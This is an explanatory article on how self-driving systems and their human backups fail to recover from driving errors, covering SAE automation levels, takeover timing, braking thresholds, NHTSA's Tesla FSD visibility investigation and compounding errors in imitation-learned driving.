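# How self-driving cars and their human backups fail to recover from driving errors

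## What is supposed to happen when a self-driving system makes a mistake?

Driving automation is hardware and software that continuously steers a car, controls its speed, or does both. The products on the road in 2026 differ in how much of the driving they take over. Some private cars let the driver release the wheel on a motorway but require them to keep watching the road. Robotaxis carry paying passengers through cities with nobody in the driver's seat. People call all of these "self-driving", but many engineers avoid the term because it doesn't distinguish a car that needs constant watching from one that needs no driver.

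Designers expect self-driving systems to make mistakes, so each design has a backup. The backup may be the software itself, a driver who is watching the road, a driver who can do something else until the car alerts them to take over, or, in some fleets, a remote worker. Whether the backup works depends mostly on how soon the error is detected and how much time is left to respond.

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering association's standard better known as J3016. SAE issued the current text in April 2021, and a technically equivalent international version, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), followed in August. The German standards institute's project page, DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation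 systems*, lists a committee draft of a revision and dates the start of that work to August 2023. No new edition had appeared by September 2026, when the British standards body still listed the 2021 ISO/SAE text as current and under review.

### Sensing, deciding and acting

J3016 splits driving into six subtasks: steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. It excludes choosing the destination and the route. Sorting the six subtasks into sensing, deciding and acting makes an error easier to follow.

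In a sensing error, the system misses an object, reports one that is not there, or puts a real one in the wrong category. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, describes this problem in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E. The car's radar and camera can mistake a road sign, an overpass or a bridge abutment for a stationary vehicle. The risk grows with distance, and a car travelling fast has to detect objects from further away.

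A deciding error is a wrong choice of action, which can happen even when the system has perceived the scene correctly. Designers can build in such an error on purpose. Braking hard on a motorway because the software has mistaken a bridge for a car endangers the traffic behind, so Ford designed its cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles above 65 mph (105 km/h), meaning vehicles that the sensors have never registered as moving. As a result, the system does not slow even for a real stopped car that it has correctly detected.

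In an acting error, the command is right but the car fails to carry it out. J3016 gives the example of a faulty brake caliper that pulls the car to the left during braking.

The standard reserves the term "system failure" for malfunctions. It excludes momentary lapses that come from the inherent design limits of a driver-support feature. The Ford cruise control that holds its speed towards a stopped car has therefore not failed in this sense, because no component is broken and there is no fault to report. The distinction makes sense for engineering purposes, but the driver faces the same stopped car either way. "Error" is the more useful word because it covers both malfunctions and design limits.

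### Who must notice, and who must fix it

J3016 sorts automation into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the system can drive anywhere a competent human could). Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most here, and they differ in who has to notice when something goes wrong and who has to correct it.

| Level | Who must notice the error? | Who must fix it? | What may the person do meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
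| 2 | The driver | The driver | Watch the road, in some cars with hands off the wheel |
| 3 | The system, except for mechanical failures that anyone in the seat would feel | The person, once the car asks | Look away, but stay ready to drive |
| 4 | The system | The system | Ride as a passenger, even asleep |

At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, and the driver does everything else. According to SAE International, this is because there are events that such a system cannot recognise or respond to. Ford's BlueCruise, the hands-free system in the Mach-E, is Level 2. So are two systems described in DeMattia, *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*. One will change lanes, overtake and take exits at up to 85 mph without hands on the wheel, and the other drives from door to door through a city. Although both look a lot like a car that drives itself,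 Mercedes classes the city system as Level 2, and its driver has to pay attention and take over whenever necessary.

The level, then, does not measure skill. The manufacturer assigns it, as a statement of the role it designed the system to play, and SAE holds that no set of tests could establish it from outside. It also describes what the person ought to be doing, whatever the person is in fact doing. A Level 2 driver absorbed in a phone is still the driver. (The levels are technical categories; legal responsibility is a separate matter.)

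At Level 3, the system does all of the driving, including monitoring the road, within set conditions. The person may stop monitoring but must remain what SAE calls "receptive". SAE compares this to hearing a phone ring and answering it without having been listening for it. The equivalent of the ring is the takeover request, the car's signal for the human to resume driving, which J3016 calls a "request to intervene" and UN rules call a "transition demand". The person must also respond to an obvious mechanical failure, such as a burst tyre pulling the car sideways, whether or not a request comes, but SAE does not expect them to notice a less obvious fault, such as glass missing from a door mirror.

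Level 3 has struggled in the market. Mercedes and BMW are giving it up for now, according to the German trade magazine Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*. But General Motors plans to launch an "eyes-off" system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ and then extend it to large SUVs and pickups, according to Walford's *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026).

At Level 4, the system must also recover on its own. Waymo's robotaxis are a familiar example, and Božović (2026) uses them to explain the whole scale of automation levels in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*. A remote worker may still help, for example by looking through the car's cameras and confirming that an object in the lane is an empty bag. SAE calls this remote assistance and does not count it as driving, because the software keeps control of the car throughout.

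The conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather, are called its operational design domain. A domain might be dry motorways with clear lane markings, or a mapped part of one city. Level 3 and 4 systems have to prevent themselves from running outside their domain. J3016 does not require this of Level 2 systems, which can enforce their limits inconsistently. Ford restricts hands-free BlueCruise to certain mapped highways, but the NTSB found that roadworks alone do not switch it off, although closed or narrowed lanes usually do.

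### The fallback

When the automation fails or reaches the edge of its domain, someone or something has to bring the car to safety, which is called the fallback. J3016 treats the fallback as a separate function from driving, because a system that drives well in normal conditions may be unable to cope with its own breakdown. A Level 3 car might be able to pull over by itself onto an empty hard shoulder but not on a bridge. If it needs the human even some of the time, it stays at Level 3.

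A Level 4 car has to reach a minimal risk condition, which J3016 defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Ideally, the car parks on the shoulder with its hazard lights flashing. But the definition does not require a safe location, so stopping in its current lane can qualify.

As a cruder last resort, the vehicle may brake to a stop in its path if a Level 3 user never responds to the request to take over, or if a Level 4 car loses even its backup power. SAE calls this a failure mitigation strategy and distinguishes it from the fallback, because by then the automation has either handed over control or stopped working.

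Automatic emergency braking, which brakes when a collision appears imminent, is not part of the automation levels because it acts only for a moment. In a Level 2 car, it is a separate backup for both the driver and the cruise control, but it has limits. Ford's version requires high confidence from the radar and camera combined before it brakes, and the NTSB notes that a driver can switch it off and still use BlueCruise. From Level 3 upwards, emergency braking is part of the driving system.

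### Announced and silent failures

Some errors come with a warning. As J3016 describes it, when a radar fails in a Level 3 car, the system detects the fault, issues a takeover request, slows down, and keeps driving for "at least several seconds" while the person gets ready. The standard gives no exact figure. A lower-level feature can stop much more abruptly. If the camera behind a simple lane-steering function fails, the car may stop steering at the same instant it shows a message, leaving the driver no time to prepare.

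A silent failure is an error that the system does not detect, so it gives no warning. For example, the car might fail to detect a lorry across the road, or follow the wrong line through roadworks, while its display does not change. J3016 mentions such failures only briefly, including "undiagnosed" system errors among the events that someone has to detect and respond to.

At Level 2, the design assigns the driver the job of catching the system's errors. This job is demanding. The car may not sound a chime or show a message, so the driver can catch an error only by already watching the road and seeing that the car is not doing what it should.

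At Level 3, it is hard to say who is responsible for handling a mistake. In J3016's list of roles, the system determines whether it has failed or is about to leave its domain and, if so, issues a timely request for the human to take over. If it wrongly concludes that nothing is wrong, it makes no request, and the person may be reading, as the design permits. They would notice a burst tyre but not a lorry that the system had missed. Level 3 therefore relies less than Level 2 on human attention and more on the car's ability to detect its own errors, which is not obviously safer. Level 4 relies on the same ability, with no human driver to fall back on.

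### The rescue as a chain of times

Suppose somebody does notice. The rescue still has to finish in time, and it is made of steps that each take a while. The error begins. The driver or the system detects it. If the system made the detection, it alerts the human, who looks up, works out what is happening, and brakes or steers. Then the car needs time to slow down or change course. The condition for success is

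detection + alert + looking + understanding + acting + car's response < time budget

The time budget is the time from the takeover request, or from the moment the hazard becomes visible, to the collision or system limit. If the budget starts at the request, the system has already used some of the available time to detect the hazard and alert the human. A late request therefore leaves less time to recover, just as a slow human response does.

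Researchers usually measure takeover time, which runs from the takeover request (or from the critical event, if there is no request) to the driver's first deliberate control action. This measure leaves out the time needed to avoid the crash after that first action. A driver who first touches the brake half a second before impact has therefore taken over within the time available, but too late to prevent the crash.

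A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h, or about 67 mph) is just above the speed at which Ford's cruise control stops responding to stationary vehicles. If 3 seconds pass before the driver touches the brake, the car travels 90 metres in that time. If 10 seconds pass, it travels 300 metres. These times are round figures for illustration, not measurements of drivers. Braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, so braking hard at 7 m/s² on a dry road adds 900 ÷ 14, or about 64 metres. The car therefore takes about 154 metres to stop with the 3-second delay and 364 metres with the 10-second delay.

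If a stopped car in the lane becomes recognisable at 200 metres, and the driver of the self-driving car brakes 3 seconds later, the car stops about 46 metres short of it. If the driver takes 10 seconds to brake, the self-driving car hits the stopped car at full speed after 6.7 seconds, more than 3 seconds before the driver would have braked. The longest delay that still allows a full stop at this distance is about 4.5 seconds.

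If a crest, a bend or darkness cuts the view to 100 metres, that allowance shrinks to 1.2 seconds. A driver who needs 3 seconds then has only 10 metres left for braking and hits the stopped car at nearly 28 m/s. Steering around it can take less room than braking, but the next lane has to be free. A slower car takes longer to cover the visible distance and needs less room to stop, so at 20 m/s the same 100 metres would allow a delay of about 3.6 seconds.

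The same calculation illustrates how little margin a Level 2 driver has. According to the NTSB, Ford's driver-facing camera issues its first alert after the driver has looked away from the road continuously for 5 seconds. At 30 m/s, the car travels 150 metres in that time. A driver who looks down just as the stopped car comes into view at 200 metres, and looks up at the alert, has 50 metres left, which is less than the car needs to brake even if the driver reacts instantly.

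For a Level 3 car, a 10-second handover is reasonable when the system can detect the need for it far ahead, such as at the end of the mapped motorway, which it can identify kilometres in advance. Under J3016, responding to urgent hazards, such as a stopped vehicle 200 metres ahead, is part of the system's normal driving. But if the software does not detect the stopped vehicle, it neither brakes nor requests a takeover, so it makes no difference whether the person in the seat would have needed 3 seconds or 10 to respond.

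## Why does a driving system often not notice that it is wrong?

A car that drives into a stopped vehicle may well have detected it beforehand, perhaps as a radar echo or a dark patch in the camera image, but too weakly to make the car brake. Engineers choose in advance how strong the evidence must be before the car brakes, and they have good reasons not to set that threshold too low. They face a similar choice in writing the software that checks whether the sensors are working well enough for driving.

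### The false-alarm trade-off

Detection software gives each object a score for how likely it is to be an obstacle, and the car brakes if the score passes a threshold. With a low threshold, the car brakes for almost every stopped vehicle, but also for signs and bridges. Raising the threshold reduces needless braking, but the car then misses more real obstacles. Better sensors can reduce both kinds of error, while changing the threshold alone reduces one kind only by increasing the other.

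The trade-off is especially severe on motorways because stopped cars in the lane are so rare. As an illustration, suppose a car passes 1,000 roadside objects an hour, its software mistakes 1 in 100,000 of them for a stopped vehicle, and a real stopped vehicle blocks its lane once every 10,000 hours. In 10,000 hours, the car would pass 10 million objects and brake by mistake for 100 of them, while braking once for a real stopped vehicle. About 99% of its braking events would be false alarms, even though the software classified 99.999% of harmless objects correctly.

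Whether that is too many depends on how much harm each error does. Let p be the probability that the detected object is real, H the harm of hitting it, and h the average harm of braking for nothing. Braking is the better choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × h

In the example, the odds that the object is real are 1 to 100, so the car should brake if a collision is more than 100 times as harmful as braking needlessly. A collision at motorway speed plausibly is that harmful, since most needless braking probably causes nothing worse than a fright.

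Designers of Level 2 cars can still defend a higher threshold for braking, because they expect the driver to avoid most stopped cars anyway. If an attentive driver would avoid 99 out of 100, automatic braking makes a difference only in the remaining case, and a collision would have to be 10,000 times as harmful as needless braking to justify the lower threshold. But drivers may pay less attention because the car usually brakes, which would weaken this defence. The defence doesn't apply to Level 3 and 4 cars, where nobody has to watch the road.

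Requiring two sensors to agree cuts false alarms. If a radar and a camera each mistake 1 in 1,000 harmless objects for a stopped car, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same object only once in a million. That would leave 10 false brakings per real hazard in the example. But the system will also miss more real stopped cars, because both sensors must detect them. If each sensor detects 95% of stopped cars, both will detect only about 90%.

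Designers can also require less evidence for a milder response. In the Ford Mustang Mach-E, according to the NTSB, a moving object detected only by radar can trigger a collision warning but not emergency braking. In the test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber's engineers instead built in a one-second delay before hard braking so that the system could be more certain braking was needed.

### Ford's 65 mph rule

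Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control does not slow for vehicles that it has never detected moving, which makes sense given how radar works. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well, and anything travelling along a motorway at 60 mph is almost certainly a vehicle, but a stationary echo could come from an overpass or a bridge abutment. By ignoring everything that has never moved, the software filters out nearly all signs and bridges. It can still respond to a car that brakes to a halt within range of the sensors, but not to one that broke down before the Ford came near.

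Ford told the NTSB that it believed it handled the risk of false detections in line with the rest of the industry. Even below 65 mph, the car slows only if the sensors classify the object as a real hazard. A sudden lane change can also keep the cruise control from responding.

Ford allows hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, so between 65 and 80 mph a driver may have both hands off the wheel while the cruise control does not respond to stationary vehicles. The owner's manual warns that cruise control is not a collision avoidance system, but it doesn't mention the 65 mph cut-off. A driver who has seen the car slow for stationary traffic at 50 mph has no obvious reason to suspect that it will behave differently at 70.

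Automatic emergency braking is supposed to cover this gap, and according to the manual it can detect stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed. But Ford's representatives told the NTSB that they would not expect current systems combining radar and camera to detect a stationary vehicle confidently enough to brake for it at motorway speed in the dark.

Safety ratings did not expose the weakness, because the tests were too slow. When Ford built these cars, the US government's rating programme and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, tested emergency braking against a stopped car at no more than 25 mph. Europe's Euro NCAP tested it at up to 80 km/h (50 mph). The Mach-E performed well in all three programmes. The Institute raised its test speed to 43 mph in April 2025, which is still far below motorway speed.

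A US federal standard goes further. From September 2029, most new cars sold in the US will have to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night, and at least start braking at speeds up to about 90 mph. Above 62 mph, the standard does not specify how much the car must slow down.

Even late braking could prevent many deaths, though. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph that starts braking hard 146 feet (about 45 metres) from a stopped vehicle would hit it at about 39 mph. It cites crash research by Doecke and others that puts the probability of serious or fatal injury at about 76% for an impact at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph. This weakens part of the case for ignoring stationary objects at high speed. A car with only weak evidence of an obstacle at 200 metres can wait until it is closer and the evidence is better, and still brake early enough to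 make the crash much less severe, provided that its sensors can recognise a dark, stationary car at 45 metres.

### Tesla's degraded cameras

Even a well-chosen threshold helps little if glare or fog degrades the image. The car then has to detect that its sensors are no longer good enough and tell the driver. The longest public investigation of this problem concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system that relies entirely on cameras.

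Tesla's cars once used radar as well as cameras. In mid-2021 the company began to move to cameras alone. It developed what the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), calls a degradation detection system, which should recognise when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver. Fog and low sun impair cameras much more than radar, so dropping radar made this warning more important.

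On 28 November 2023, a Tesla running FSD hit and killed a pedestrian. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began work on an update to the degradation detection system the next day. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation (PE24031) covering about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a car running FSD entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust.

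NHTSA first asked whether FSD could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately. By March 2026 it had narrowed the suspected defect to the car's failure to detect that its own perception had degraded and to warn the driver. In a Level 2 system, this would be a more serious defect than driving badly in fog, because a driver is there to take over but has less reason to do so if the system gives no sign of trouble.

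On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its preliminary investigation to an Engineering Analysis, EA26002, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. By then the count had risen to nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

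Tesla concluded that the update it began in June 2024 "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. This is weak support for the update, because a crash could be affected without being prevented, and by Tesla's account the update would not have changed the other six. However, the nine crashes cannot show how often the system fails, because when a warning came in time and the driver took over, there was no crash to report.

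Some failures probably go unreported too. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD running, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

The NHTSA document that opened the new stage, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), extends the investigation to about 3.2 million vehicles and adds six recent incidents for analysis. It also records doubts about both the original and updated versions of the degradation detection system. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. On an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla said that a new technique, "direct photon counting", eliminated the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind that statement.

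NHTSA made the request in a 24-item letter dated 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several of the questions concern the trade-off between missed hazards and false alarms. NHTSA asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking and slowdowns in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused the system to miss more real problems. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. A less noticeable alert could delay the driver's response even if the software recognises the problem in time.

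In another item, NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise that its view is obscured, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert FSD switches itself off. Whether an error can be corrected in time depends on delays like these. NHTSA also asks Tesla to list the conditions that the system cannot recognise at all. It counts any crash in which FSD was running at some point in the 15 seconds before impact, so a crash still counts if FSD disengages at the last moment.

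In the letter, NHTSA also asks for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the company had handed over earlier. The agency considers the document particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras alone. The document isn't public, and the title alone doesn't establish what Tesla's engineers concluded.

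NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they had to act themselves. In its letter, the agency quotes 15 public messages about FSD, including a Tesla post that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether each is accurate. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, had already questioned Tesla about statements from August 2025, including one that a coming update would reduce the need for driver attention.

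Tesla has responded to NHTSA throughout the investigation, but mostly out of public view. NHTSA sent its first set of questions in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), and the company asked the agency to keep the marked parts of Tesla's answer secret permanently. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla argued that competitors could use the material to improve their own vehicles and that "nefarious actors" could use it to smear the brand. A later answer was entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) seeks the same protection for data on 22 reported incidents, and its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) seeks it for data on another eight.

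Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. A week before the deadline, Tesla asked for six more weeks on eight of the 24 items, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for those to 23 September. The eight include the questions about "Radar Saves Us", photon counting, the nine crashes and the effort to reduce false braking. Since then, NHTSA does not appear to have published any of Tesla's answers, announced a recall or closed the case.

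### How a car can check its own perception

Tesla's degradation detector is a runtime monitor, a check that runs while the car is driving and estimates whether the main software's output is reliable. The monitor can't compare that output with what is really on the road, because if the car had a dependable record of that, it would drive by it instead. The monitor therefore has to rely on indirect signs of error.

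One such sign is disagreement between sensors. If radar detects an object 80 metres ahead and the camera shows an empty lane, one of them is wrong. Comparing sensors works best when they fail for different reasons, as radar and cameras do in fog. But disagreement doesn't show which sensor is wrong, and false radar echoes from bridges make it fairly common. In one of the two fatal Mach-E crashes, the system combining radar and camera data detected the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, most likely from radar alone, but did not brake because its confidence in the detection was too low.

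A camera-only car can check for errors by comparing images from overlapping cameras, or successive images from the same camera. A lorry that was 50 metres ahead a moment ago cannot have vanished, so if it disappears from the software's model of the road, something has probably gone wrong. This check could catch the cases in which FSD lost track of a vehicle, but not those in which it never detected the vehicle, because there would be no earlier detection to compare with.

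Uncertainty estimates use the main software's own scores. Suppose a neural network, the kind of learned software that interprets camera images, assigns a patch of road raw scores of 6 for "empty road", 1 for "sign" and 0 for "car". A standard formula called softmax turns these into percentages by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

e⁶ ÷ (e⁶ + e¹ + e⁰) = 403.4 ÷ 407.1 ≈ 99%

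The 99% measures how much higher the network scores "empty road" than its other options. Engineers can adjust such percentages to reflect the actual error rate on images like those in the test set, but the adjusted percentages can be wrong in unusual light. If glare hides a car, that patch of the image may look like empty road and get a high score, so a monitor that raises an alarm when confidence falls below 90% will not go off.

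Engineers can better estimate how uncertain a network is by training several networks separately and measuring how much their answers differ. The networks tend to disagree where the training images leave room for doubt. But they usually learn from the same data, so they can all agree on a wrong answer. And if a detector reports only the objects it finds, it gives no confidence score for a car it has missed. Designers can address this by making it also report how certain it is that each stretch of road is clear.

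Other monitors look for unfamiliar inputs. They measure how far a new image, or the network's internal response to it, lies from the training data, and raise an alarm if the distance is too large. This can catch a dust storm that resembles nothing in the data, but it can also cause a false alarm over something new and harmless, such as an oddly painted bus. Missing a real error is more dangerous. The software can overlook a car in a scene that looks ordinary, and the monitor then raises no alarm because the scene is close to the training data.

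A confident error passes all of these checks largely because they respond to signs that usually accompany mistakes, such as disagreement, hesitation or strangeness, and a confident error produces none of them. Adding a monitor helps only to the extent that its failures are independent of the failures it is meant to catch. Suppose perception goes dangerously wrong in 1 situation in 1,000, and the monitor misses 1 problem in 10. If the two are unrelated, an error goes undetected in 1 situation in 10,000. If the same glare disrupts both perception and the monitor, so that the monitor misses half of the errors, the rate is 1 in 2,000. The second rate is probably more realistic when both depend on the same cameras.

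Many monitors are also learned software, with their own training data and thresholds. In its July letter, NHTSA names two of Tesla's monitors, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, the agency asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test it, and where Tesla set the threshold. It also asks how many real problems each monitor detected, how many it missed, and how many false alarms it raised. Those counts would be much better evidence of the system's reliability than nine crashes, and Tesla had to supply them by the original August deadline.

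Lowering the monitor's threshold would catch more errors but also cause more false alarms. If visibility is dangerously bad in 1 minute out of 10,000 and the monitor wrongly reports a problem in 1 minute out of 1,000, the driver gets a false warning about every 17 hours of driving, and about ten false warnings for every real one. A Level 2 driver may learn to ignore them. In a Level 3 car, each one could interrupt whatever the person is doing with a request to take over, and a robotaxi might stop in traffic for no reason.

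Waiting for more evidence reduces these false alarms but delays the warning. If a monitor needs two seconds of poor images before it issues a warning, a car moving at 30 metres per second will travel 60 metres first. Checking each moment separately avoids that delay, but it can miss the gradual drift that learned driving software is prone to, because no single moment looks wrong.

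## Why can a small driving error grow instead of being corrected?

When a car drifts 20 centimetres towards the kerb, a simple lane-keeping controller measures its distance from the middle of the lane and steers it back. Software that learned to drive by copying people has no such built-in rule. It steers back only if it learned how from its training data, and good human driving contains few examples of recovering from errors.

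In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, engineers record what a car's cameras showed and how the human steered, then train a neural network to predict the steering from the images. Training treats each image separately, but on the road each steering command changes what the camera shows next. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few images of the road from anywhere else. After a slightly wrong command, the next image differs slightly from the recordings, the network's next prediction is likely to be worse, and the car moves further from anything in its training data. The problem is as old as the method, which *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces to Pomerleau's work in 1988.

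### How fast errors can add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose the software makes a wrong decision with probability ε at each step, a drive lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). If a mistake spoiled only the step in which it happened, the extra cost of a drive would be εT. Their bound is much looser:

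cost of the software's drive ≤ cost of the human's drive + εT²

A 10-second drive at 10 decisions a second gives T = 100. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, isolated mistakes would spoil an average of 0.1 steps per drive. The bound allows up to 10 spoiled steps, or one second of the drive. For a 20-second drive, these figures rise to 0.2 and 40 steps.

The bound grows with the square of the time because an early mistake can spoil every step after it. A car that never recovers loses all 100 steps if it errs at the first, and 41 if it errs at the sixtieth. Its expected loss is roughly ε × (100 + 99 + … + 1), or about 5 steps. This is half the bound, but it also grows with the square of the time.

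This is a worst case, because Ross and Bagnell measure ε only in situations the human driver reached and must allow for the software doing as badly as possible everywhere else. Real software often does better. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a project in an open-source driving simulator, describes a cloned driver that left the lane or the road, steered back and continued along its route. Its training data contained no demonstrations of recovery, only starting positions up to 25 centimetres and 3 degrees off. The author offers this as an observation and does not report how often it happened.

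It also matters whether a mistake can be undone. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) uses u for the most bad steps that one wrong decision can add if an expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the software has error rate ε in the situations that its own driving leads to, it makes at most uεT more bad steps than the expert over a drive of T steps. If an expert could recover from any mistake within 5 bad steps, this limit would be 0.5 steps in the 10-second example, compared with 10 under the older bound. If the mistake puts the car in a ditch, u can be as large as T, and the new bound is then no better than the older one.

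*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) challenges the claim that the extra error must grow with T². It studies the logarithmic loss, a common training rule that penalises the network by log(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the human's action. The proof considers the chance that the software departs from the human at any point in a drive. Until it departs, it is in the same situations the human was in, so errors cannot compound. If the same network makes every decision, this chance falls with the number of example drives and does not rise with their length. The extra error then grows with T instead of T². If only a single outcome counts, such as whether the car crashes, the extra error need not grow with T at all.

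The result holds only if the network can reproduce the human's driving exactly and the human always does the same thing in the same situation. Neither condition is very realistic for road traffic. Foster and colleagues show that when the human's behaviour varies, the number of example drives needed can again grow with T².

Steering adds another difficulty because it is continuous. Software can match an expert's chess move exactly, but its steering angle will nearly always be off by a fraction of a degree. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in some continuous control problems the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the system would settle down by itself after a disturbance. The result covers any method that learns only from the expert's data and produces a smooth policy without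 complicated randomness.

In a made-up example where each steering decision leaves the car's offset 5% larger, an offset of 1 centimetre grows exponentially, reaching 1.3 metres after 100 decisions. If each decision instead leaves it 5% smaller, the offset shrinks to less than a tenth of a millimetre. Simchowitz and colleagues show that errors grow exponentially in some problems, but not that ordinary driving is one of them. They also identify ways to avoid this growth, such as having the network commit to several actions at a time or using demonstrations that spread widely enough around the usual path. Most practical remedies try to supply such demonstrations.

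### Training a car to recover

The most direct remedy is to collect training examples from the situations the software reaches when it drives. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a procedure for this called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Engineers first train a network on recordings of an expert driving. Then the network drives, and the expert marks the right action for each situation it reaches, including those caused by its mistakes. The engineers add these examples to the earlier ones, train a new network on the whole collection, and let that one drive. If the network tends to drift toward the outside of bends, the next round of data will contain many views from that position, each with a command to steer back in.

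The expert's time is expensive, and *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) identifies manual labelling as the limit on how far DAgger can scale. Letting a half-trained network drive a real car is also dangerous. Recent projects avoid both problems by using a simulator, where a program with access to the exact map can replace the human expert.

An earlier solution was to add simulated drift to the training data. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at NVIDIA (2016) trained a network to steer directly from a camera image. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes how the team used extra cameras, mounted to the left and right, to record what the central camera would have shown if the car had moved sideways. The engineers warped the images to create other shifts, and paired each shifted image with a steering command that would return the car to the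 middle of the lane.

Warped images have their own problems. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, used a more modern version of the technique at comma.ai, the company behind the driver-assistance system openpilot. They typically had to keep the shifts below 4 metres, because the distortions grow with distance. A network can also learn to infer the shift from the distortions, which doesn't help on a real road, where there are none. The other cars in a warped image also stay where they were in the original, although a real driver might react to a car swerving towards them.

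In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Waymo's Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale altered the driving itself, perturbing recorded human trajectories so that some ended in collisions or went off the road. Because the model should not simply copy such examples, the team added penalties for undesirable events and a reward for progress. Neither the NVIDIA nor the Waymo system is current, but engineers still use the approach. *SimScale* (2025), for example, generated 147,000 simulated recovery scenes from a collection of about 100,000 recorded ones.

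Reinforcement learning can work without the expert. The software drives in a simulator and receives a score, perhaps for making progress without hitting anything, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The software therefore learns from its own mistakes from the start. But somebody has to design the score, and a badly chosen one can teach the wrong trade-off. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement training on recorded scenes can reduce the safety margin in exchange for more progress. *DriveMLP* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with imitation by rewarding the software for staying close to the human's path while it drives in simulation.

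### Why recorded drives hide the problem

A planner, the software that chooses the car's path, can score well on recorded drives and still be unable to recover from its own errors. In an open-loop test, the planner receives a recorded moment and produces a plan for the next few seconds. The test scores that plan and moves on to another recorded moment, with the car wherever the human driver had steered it. In a closed-loop test, the car moves according to the plan, and the next image shows the result.

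Suppose a planner lets the car drift 5 centimetres to the right every second. In an open-loop test with 4-second plans, each plan ends 20 centimetres off, which looks small, and the next plan starts from the human driver's position again. In a closed-loop test, the car follows its own plans, so after 40 seconds it is 2 metres off and has left its lane.

Open-loop scores can also reward the wrong skill. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) says that scores based on distance from the human's path tend to favour trivial planners and ones that rely on the car's recent motion. If the human has already begun to brake for a red light, a planner can score well by continuing to brake, without detecting the light. When the planner is driving, it has to detect the light and start braking itself. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds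 that scoring against recordings penalises sensible alternatives to what the human did. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) points out that a high-scoring path may even be hard for the car to follow.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that two models with identical prediction error could differ dramatically in how well they drove. The comma.ai team produced an especially clear example of this. It trained one network by copying recordings and two by letting them drive in simulators, then tested all three in a separate simulator, starting the car slightly out of position.

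| Training method | Average error on recorded drives | Lane-centring tests passed | Lane changes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recordings | 0.361 | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 |
| Driving in warped recordings | 0.369 | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 |
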